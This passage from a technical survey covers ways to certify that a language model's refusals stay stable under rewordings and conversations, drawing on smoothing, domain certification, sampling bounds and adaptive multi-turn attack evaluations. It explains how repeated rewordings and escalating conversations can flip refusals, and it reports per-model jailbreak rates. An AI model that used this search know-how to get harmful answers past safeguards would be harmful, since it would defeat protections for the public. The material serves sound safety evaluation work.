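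This also undermines the Clopper-Pearson bound, which assumes that the label being counted was fixed before the trials. Here the first few answers define the labels. A developer can fix this by using one sample to choose a representative answer and a fresh sample to count matches, which gives a valid lower bound on the probability of a match. But when a user sends a different wording, the deployed system builds its groups again and may choose a different representative, so the certificate doesn't determine which text the system returns.

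The error theorem doesn't fully cover grouping either. It assumes that there are only two kinds of answer and that every mistake turns one kind into the other. Seferis and colleagues call the extension to more kinds straightforward, but with many groups a mistaken comparison can also start a new group or split an old one. The number of comparisons can also grow quickly. If 1,000 answers all differ, the algorithm makes 499,500 comparisons.

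Grouping answers works poorly for refusals. "That would be illegal", "I can't help with that" and "Please call a locksmith" might form three groups, none with a majority, although all three are refusals. A refuse-or-comply judge would count them together.

### Keeping the answer within a distance

Another repair is to certify that the answer changes little, instead of requiring it to stay identical. Kumar and Goldstein developed this idea in *Center Smoothing* (2021) for networks whose outputs are structured objects instead of labels. The method requires a way to measure the distance between outputs. It collects the outputs for many altered copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them.

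The guarantee holds because two balls must overlap. Suppose a ball of radius R around the central answer contains 85% of the answers to the original prompt, and a rewording can shift any probability by at most 30 percentage points. The same ball then contains at least 55% of the answers to the reworded prompt. The smallest ball that holds half of those answers has a radius of at most R, and it must overlap the first ball because 55% and 50% add up to more than 100%. The two centres are therefore at most 2R apart.

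The difficulty with text is choosing a distance between answers. Edit distance satisfies the mathematical requirements, but "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" are one word apart, while two polite refusals may differ in every word. Distance between sentence embeddings reflects the topic, so a refusal to discuss lock-picking may be close to a lesson on how to do it. With either distance, a radius large enough to contain most refusals would probably also contain some harmful answers.

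A harm score would work better. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a five-level scale and counts level 3 and above as harmful. Level 1 is explicit refusal, level 2 is indirect refusal, level 3 is partial compliance, and level 5 is full compliance. If 60% of the answers to the original prompt are at level 1 and 25% are at level 2, the centre is level 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains 85% of the answers. The general guarantee allows the centre to move two levels, to partial compliance.

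On a one-dimensional scale, the median gives a stronger result. At least 55% of the answers to the reworded prompt remain at level 1 or 2, so the median can't exceed level 2. The developer could certify that the median answer is at worst an indirect refusal, without forcing every borderline answer into one of two classes. But the certificate again depends on a judge to assign the levels.

### Bounding one answer under every possible prompt

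*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of a particular unwanted answer y for every prompt, so it needs neither the judge nor the rewording set. Its method, VALID, uses a large language model L and a much smaller guide model G. Developers train the guide only on text from the assistant's intended subject, such as medical questions and answers.

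1. The large model writes an answer y to the user's prompt x.
2. The system computes L(y|x), the probability of that answer under the large model, and G(y), its probability under the guide, which never sees the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most k times the number of tokens N in the answer, the system returns y.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then returns "Abstained".

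An answer can pass step 3 only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). A single attempt therefore produces and accepts y with at most that probability, and T attempts multiply the limit by at most T. Writing M for the complete system,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound holds for every paraphrase, translation, suffix and role-play. It doesn't require a kernel, a certified radius or a definition of when two prompts have the same meaning.

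For example, take a 40-token answer with k = 5 and one attempt. If the guide gives its tokens an average probability of 1/1024, no prompt can make the model produce that exact answer with a probability above 2^(−200), or about 10^(−60). If the guide gives them an average of 1/8, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't restrict the answer. The method works if the guide gives unwanted answers low probabilities, as in the first case, and wanted answers higher ones, as in the second.

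In their medical experiment, Emde and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the large model and a guide with 184 million parameters. The unwanted texts were answers to general-knowledge questions. At the setting that best separated the two kinds of answer, the system rejected 99% of the unwanted answers and 1% of the medical ones. When they chose k so that the system rejected 10% of the medical answers, 95% of the unwanted answers had a bound below 10^(−10). This also held in two other experiments, on Shakespeare's plays and computing news.

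Tighter bounds make the system less useful. To get the bound for every listed unwanted answer below 10^(−5), the medical system had to reject 15% of good answers in a single attempt. On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, the large model scored 73.4% on its own. When a question counted only if the certified system would also accept the correct written answer, the score was 66.7% with a bound of 10^(−5) and 47.7% with 10^(−10).

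The bound applies only to one exact text. If a harmful answer has 20 words that each have five interchangeable forms, it has about 95 trillion versions. Limiting each version's probability to 10^(−10) doesn't usefully limit their total probability, since the limits add up to about 9,500. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum over all unwanted answers is intractable, and certify the worst case on a finite list instead. They suggest a limit of about 10^(−9) for a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one unwanted answer from the list per year. That works for a single text, which would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. For a list of 1,000 texts, the same limit allows an average of up to 315 appearances a year.

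VALID suits assistants with a narrow purpose. A guide trained only on medical text gives low probability to burglary instructions because its training data contains almost nothing like them. A general assistant has to discuss locks, chemicals and weapons in harmless contexts, so a guide broad enough to accept those answers would also accept many harmful ones. Because the guide can't use the prompt, VALID must apply the same limit to the same instructions for opening a door, whether the door belongs to the user or a neighbour.

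In a milder example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot could answer "Once a year" when asked how often to shower, because that is a good answer about tax returns. They also expect a small guide to have trouble distinguishing similar sentences with opposite meanings. They think VALID can keep a model on its subject but probably can't make it behave well within that subject. VALID also requires the large model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

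### Which text the user receives

A certificate for a label doesn't determine what text the user reads. Seferis and colleagues note that their smoothed moderation system outputs a label instead of the text that the original model produces. A product has to return something to the user, and existing designs differ in what they return.

| Design | If the decision is to refuse | If the decision is to comply |
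|---|---|---|
| Detector in front of the model | A standard refusal | The model's answer to the original prompt |
| SmoothLLM | An answer to a corrupted copy, labelled harmless | An answer to a corrupted copy, labelled harmful |
| SemanticSmooth | An answer to a rewritten copy, labelled as a refusal | An answer to a rewritten copy, labelled as compliance |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | An answer labelled as a refusal | The model's answer to the original prompt |
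| VALID | "Abstained" | The first answer that passes the test |

A system that returns one of the answers labelled as refusals may return a harmful answer that the judge mislabelled. In the earlier example, at least 64.4% of the answers to the reworded prompt were real refusals. Suppose the other 35.6% are harmful and the judge labels 34% of those as refusals. The vote is then 76.5% for refusal, so the system correctly decides to refuse. But if it picks one of the labelled refusals at random, it returns harmful text about one time in six. Someone who sent the prompt ten times would have an 82% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

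A standard refusal message removes this risk because the user never sees the answers behind the vote. It is slightly less helpful, since the model's own refusals sometimes include suggestions such as calling a locksmith or a crisis line. A developer can add such suggestions to the standard message.

A decision to comply is harder to act on. If the system sends the original prompt to the base model, the certificate doesn't cover the response, and a user with a harmless question could still receive a refusal. Returning one of the answers from the vote avoids that refusal if the judge labelled the answer correctly, but the answer responds to an altered prompt. If the kernel removed "frozen" and "program" from "How do I kill a frozen program?", the answer may be about something else.

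A developer could combine the two by answering the original prompt first and using an answer from the vote only if the judge labels the first answer a refusal. If the judge labels the answers correctly, a harmless request with a certificate of compliance then always gets an answer, usually to the prompt the user typed.

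## Statistical guarantees over a sample of rewordings

Smoothing certificates apply only to a system that votes over altered copies of each prompt. A developer who wants to ship the chat model without a wrapper can instead test it on a random sample of rewordings and calculate how often it could fail on the rest. The result is a prediction-stability certificate, which is a distributional certificate for a single decision, such as refusing to explain how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. Producing one takes four steps:

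1. Choose a request that the model refuses and a random procedure for rewording it, such as a language model with a fixed instruction and temperature.
2. Run the procedure n times independently and send each result to the chat model once.
3. Have the judge label each answer. If the model answers a rewording instead of refusing it, that rewording is a flip.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the flip rate, which is the probability that the next rewording from the same procedure is a flip.

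Suppose the model refuses all 300 of 300 rewordings. If the flip rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and it would be lower if the flip rate were higher. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the model refuses at least 99% of the distribution. A sample of 299 rewordings, all refused, would also be enough. The earlier figure of 368 for the same floor was based on an error rate of 0.025 instead of 0.05.

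One flip among the 300 rewordings would raise the upper bound on the flip rate to 1.6%. A developer who expects a few flips can still certify a flip rate of at most 1% by planning a larger sample, of 473 rewordings if one flips or 628 if two do.

The certified refusal rate also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under risk regulation, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than the exact binomial calculation. With 300 refusals out of 300, Hoeffding's inequality would certify a refusal rate of only 92.9%. The paper acknowledges that such bounds are conservative and could lead developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

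### Why a 1% flip rate doesn't stop an attacker

If the flip rate is 1%, a user who words the question once has a 1% chance of getting an answer. Someone who draws 500 rewordings from the same procedure has a chance of 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, of finding at least one flip. A lower flip rate makes the search longer but also takes more testing to certify.

| Flip rate | Straight refusals needed to certify it at 95% confidence | Chance of a flip in 500 draws | Draws for an even chance of a flip |
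|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 99% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 39% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5% | 6,932 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 0.05% | 693,147 |

More testing doesn't give the developer an advantage over the attacker. If the true flip rate equals the certified limit, an attacker who makes as many draws as the developer has a 95% chance of finding a flip, and one who makes less than a quarter as many has a 50% chance. The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the certificate can't show that.

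A real attacker may also do better than random sampling, because attackers can learn from each refusal, use wordings that the rewriter would never produce, and share a wording once it works. A flip rate of one in a million suggests that ordinary users will rarely flip a refusal by chance, but a directed search may need fewer than a million attempts.

If the model samples its answers at random, the flip rate also mixes two kinds of instability. One model might always answer 1% of the rewordings and always refuse the others, while another answers every rewording 1% of the time. Both have the same flip rate, but an attacker can defeat the second model by sending the original question repeatedly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the risk over k answers to one prompt as 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance that a single answer is harmful. It reports that testing only the model's most probable answer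 misses much of this risk, especially for models with the most safety training. A developer should therefore test at the temperature that users will get.

Repeating the original prompt before rewording it helps separate the two kinds of instability. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose a "reliance certificate" for a model's advice, for which they repeat the prompt, then reword it, then narrow and widen the situation it describes. A recommendation that changes in either of the first two tests gets the lowest of four grades. But the grade doesn't bound how often untested rewordings would change the advice, so it isn't a certificate in the sense used here.

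### What invalidates the bound

The calculation assumes that the rewordings are drawn independently. Suppose a rewriter produces ten lists of 30 rewordings, each list uses one sentence structure throughout, and the chat model's decision depends only on the structure. The developer then has ten independent observations instead of 300, and if all ten are refusals, can certify only that the refusal rate is at least 74%.

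If half of the rewriter's output is "How can I open my neighbour's door without a key?", about half of the 300 samples will be that sentence, and the certificate will cover less variety than 300 distinct rewordings would. Discarding the repeats changes the distribution being tested, so the developer must describe the new distribution in the certificate. The same applies to any other filter on the rewriter's output.

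The rewriter may miss unusual wordings. If it produces "Explain how a person with no key could get into the house next door during the owner's holiday" only once in a million draws, the model could answer that wording every time and the 99% certificate would still be true. If the distributions of users' wordings and the rewriter's were at most 0.1 apart in total variation distance, a 1% flip rate on the rewriter's wordings would mean a flip rate of at most 11% on users' wordings, but nobody can measure that distance for an attacker who hasn't written anything yet.

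A certificate also stops applying when the developer changes the model, its system prompt or its temperature. If the developer used the old 300 rewordings to fix the model, the new version needs to be tested on a fresh sample, because it may have learned to refuse those rewordings but not others.

Choosing the best of several versions needs a further correction. Suppose 20 candidate models each have a flip rate of 1%, and the developer tests each on its own 300 rewordings. The chance that at least one model passes with no flips is 63%, although each model alone has less than a 5% chance of passing. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this problem in choosing the prompt for a safety filter. It keeps the certification examples separate from the training examples and divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, certifying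 a 99% refusal rate would require 597 straight refusals from a model, about twice as many as with a single candidate.

### Soft stability

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of sampling to explanations of a classifier's decisions. A feature attribution selects the parts of an input that matter most, such as certain patches of a photograph. In one example, a classifier recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from the selected patches alone, but adding three more patches changes its prediction to a coral reef.

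An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if the prediction stays the same whichever r or fewer features one adds. Soft stability asks how often it stays the same. If α is the original selection and f(α) the prediction from it, the stability rate is

τ_r = Pr[f(α′) = f(α)],

where α′ is a uniformly random choice among all selections that contain α and at most r further features. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability.

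The algorithm draws N such selections, runs the classifier on each, and reports the share that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate τ_r to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

If every prediction in the sample stays the same, a smaller sample is enough to show that at most a fraction ε of selections change it. This is the earlier formula for unbroken runs, solved for the sample size:

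N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first formula gives 18,445 samples and the second gives 299. Jin and colleagues present the second result as a way to certify hard stability, but the theorem still allows a fraction ε of the selections to change the prediction, so it can't replace a worst-case certificate.

Both formulas also apply to refusals, because they need only independent draws with a yes-or-no result. The developer replaces the random selections with random rewordings and counts refusals instead of unchanged predictions. Jin and colleagues point out that smoothing often reduces accuracy; sampling avoids this loss.

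The uniform distribution works less well for paraphrases than for feature selections. A program can sample uniformly from all permitted selections of features, but nobody has a complete list of paraphrases. Even where a list exists, uniform sampling may be a strange choice. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five interchangeable forms, a random version changes eight words on average, and fewer than one version in 10,000 changes two words or fewer. A model could answer all of these lightly edited versions, refuse the rest, and have a refusal rate above 99.99%.

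Their smoothing theory also covers only hidden features. They prove that hiding features at random can improve a lower bound on the stability rate. If each feature stays visible with probability λ, the gap between the bound and 1 is multiplied by λ, so at λ = 0.5 a bound of 0.8 becomes 0.9. The proof treats the classifier as a function of which features are visible, but a paraphrase changes much more.

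### Prompts generated from a graph

A distributional certificate is of little use unless other people can tell which distribution it covers. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which came before the work on soft stability, certified how models treat different demographic groups over distributions of prompts. *Lumos*, the later work by Chaudhary and colleagues that argues for statistical certification, turns the specification into a computer program.

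The program starts from a graph whose nodes contain concepts or questions and whose edges link related nodes. Each run independently samples part of the graph, inserts its text into a template, sends the prompt to the model and checks the response. For the neighbour question, a developer could create separate nodes for the action, the door, the missing key and the owner's absence, with several phrasings of each. Anyone reading the program can then see which phrasings it leaves out.

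The published results concern properties other than refusal stability. Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice with at least 90% probability in scenes with a right turn in the rain. The language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. Both figures are certified lower bounds on the probability of failure, so they show that the models are unreliable on those distributions.

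### Certificates for conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, certify the risk of a harmful answer at any point in a conversation. Their main evaluation covers 68 harmful goals, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write related but less harmful questions, and kept 100. They connected two questions with an edge in a graph if their embeddings were similar but not nearly identical.

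They sample conversations from this graph in four ways. The first picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak text before each with 20% probability. The second follows a path of related questions, and the third does the same but ends on a question close to the harmful goal. The fourth favours questions closer to the goal after the model answers, and milder ones after it refuses.

They drew 50 conversations for each goal and method, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the cybercrime results for two of the methods. Each range runs from the median lower limit to the median upper limit of the 95% confidence intervals across the 40 goals.

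| Model | Random questions with some jailbreaks | Questions that react to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The often-quoted lower bound of 70% comes from DeepSeek-R1 in the first column. It is a median over goals, so some goals had lower bounds and others had higher ones. None of the six models is recent.

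For Claude Sonnet 4, changing the distribution raises the lower limit from under 3% to nearly 20%. A developer who certified only the first distribution would have made a true statement but missed most of the risk. The second column also shows that a statistical guarantee can cover an attacker who adapts, as long as the strategy is fixed beforehand and each conversation is a separate draw, but it doesn't cover an attacker with a better strategy.

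A sample of 50 conversations can reveal a frequent failure, but it is too small to certify that failures are rare. Even if none of the 50 contains a harmful answer, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.1%, so Nova Premier's figures can't improve without a larger sample.

The conversations consist of related questions rather than paraphrases. The framework allows a program to reword each question at random, but in these experiments the program only adds jailbreak text. The results still matter for refusal stability because models often refused a harmful question on its own but answered the same words after several other questions, including unrelated ones. A certificate for rewordings of a single prompt doesn't cover these cases, since the wording stayed the same.

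### Harmful answers too rare to sample

Sampling can't give a useful lower bound on the rate of a failure that never appears in the sample. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in a million attempts, a developer who collects 1,000 answers will almost certainly see no harmful ones. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the harm rate is then zero, which is consistent with a model that never fails.

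*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* avoids this problem by calculating the probabilities of particular answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive token. A program searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the true harm rate, because any harmful answers the search missed would only add to it. The bound is lower when the search is poor, but it still holds. Unlike a confidence bound, it can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

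In four experiments, each on one prompt, plain sampling with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens found no harmful answers and gave upper bounds on the harm rate between about 4% and 28%. With the same budget, the search found positive lower bounds in nearly every setting, from around 10^−34 to just over 10^−6. At a million answers a day, a rate of 10^−6 means about one harmful answer daily, while 10^−14 means one in some 270,000 years. Either rate disproves a claim that the model never gives a harmful answer, but only the first would matter in practice.

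The bound refutes a claim of stability only if it contradicts that exact claim. If a developer states that every rewording draws a refusal with a probability of at least 1 − 10^−9, one rewording with a harm rate of at least 10^−6 disproves the claim. It wouldn't refute the statement that 99% of rewordings draw a refusal, since that rewording may belong to the other 1%. In three of the experiments, the judge only checks for listed words, so the bound proves that those words can appear but not that the answer would help anyone.

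In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute both lower and upper bounds, noting that a lower bound on harm alone can never show that a model is safe. Their program extends the most probable unfinished answer first and has the judge label each finished one. Suppose finished refusals account for 60% of the probability, finished harmful answers for 15%, and unfinished answers for the remaining 25%. The refusal probability is then between 60% and 85%, and every further step narrows that range.

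They combine this calculation with sampling over prompts. In one test they drew 300 prompts that tried to extract leaked email addresses, and counted a prompt as risky if the model provably had more than a 10% chance of producing such an address. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky for each of five open models. A developer could reverse the test by drawing rewordings of a refused request and counting those that the model provably refuses with a probability of, say, at least 99%. This would distinguish a model that always answers a few wordings from one that occasionally answers all of them.

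Like VALID, the method needs the model's token probabilities. The experiments limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of possible answers grows quickly with length. A limit this short could miss an answer that refuses in its first sentence and complies in its third.

### Guarantees averaged over prompts

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) average over the inputs a system receives. They replace the full smoothing certificate, which can take 2,000 model calls per input, with a quick proxy that approves an input if the model is confident enough about one noisy copy of it.

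To set the confidence threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred typical inputs. They choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves an input that the full certificate rejects, with a correction for possible attacks. In the main version, the check then takes one model call, plus 50 to find the majority label. The guarantee is

Pr[the proxy approves the input and an attacker has changed the decision] ≤ 5%.

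The attacker may choose the worst permitted change to each input but not which inputs arrive. The 5% limit is an average over future inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it isn't guaranteed for any particular input, class or subpopulation. If 2% of the messages to a chat product ask for help with burglary, the proxy could wrongly approve all of them and stay well within the limit. So if the proxy approves the neighbour question, the developer has no guarantee about that question.

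The 5% limit on wrong approvals is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. In a test on news topics that inserted words into the texts, the full certificate covered 89.3% of texts for one insertion and 14.6% for five, while the proxy approved 70.7% and 4.5%. At five insertions, the guarantee would hold even if every approval were wrong, because fewer than 5% of texts were approved. The method suits tasks that tolerate some errors, such as auditing a large dataset.

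A prediction-stability certificate has the same weakness if it pools many requests. Suppose a developer draws requests at random from a list of 100 and rewords each one. A flip rate of 1% could mean that the model answers 1% of the rewordings of every request, or that it answers every rewording of one request and refuses all the others. The developer would need 757 straight refusals per request, or 75,700 in total, to guarantee a refusal rate of at least 99% for each request with 95% confidence that all 100 guarantees hold.
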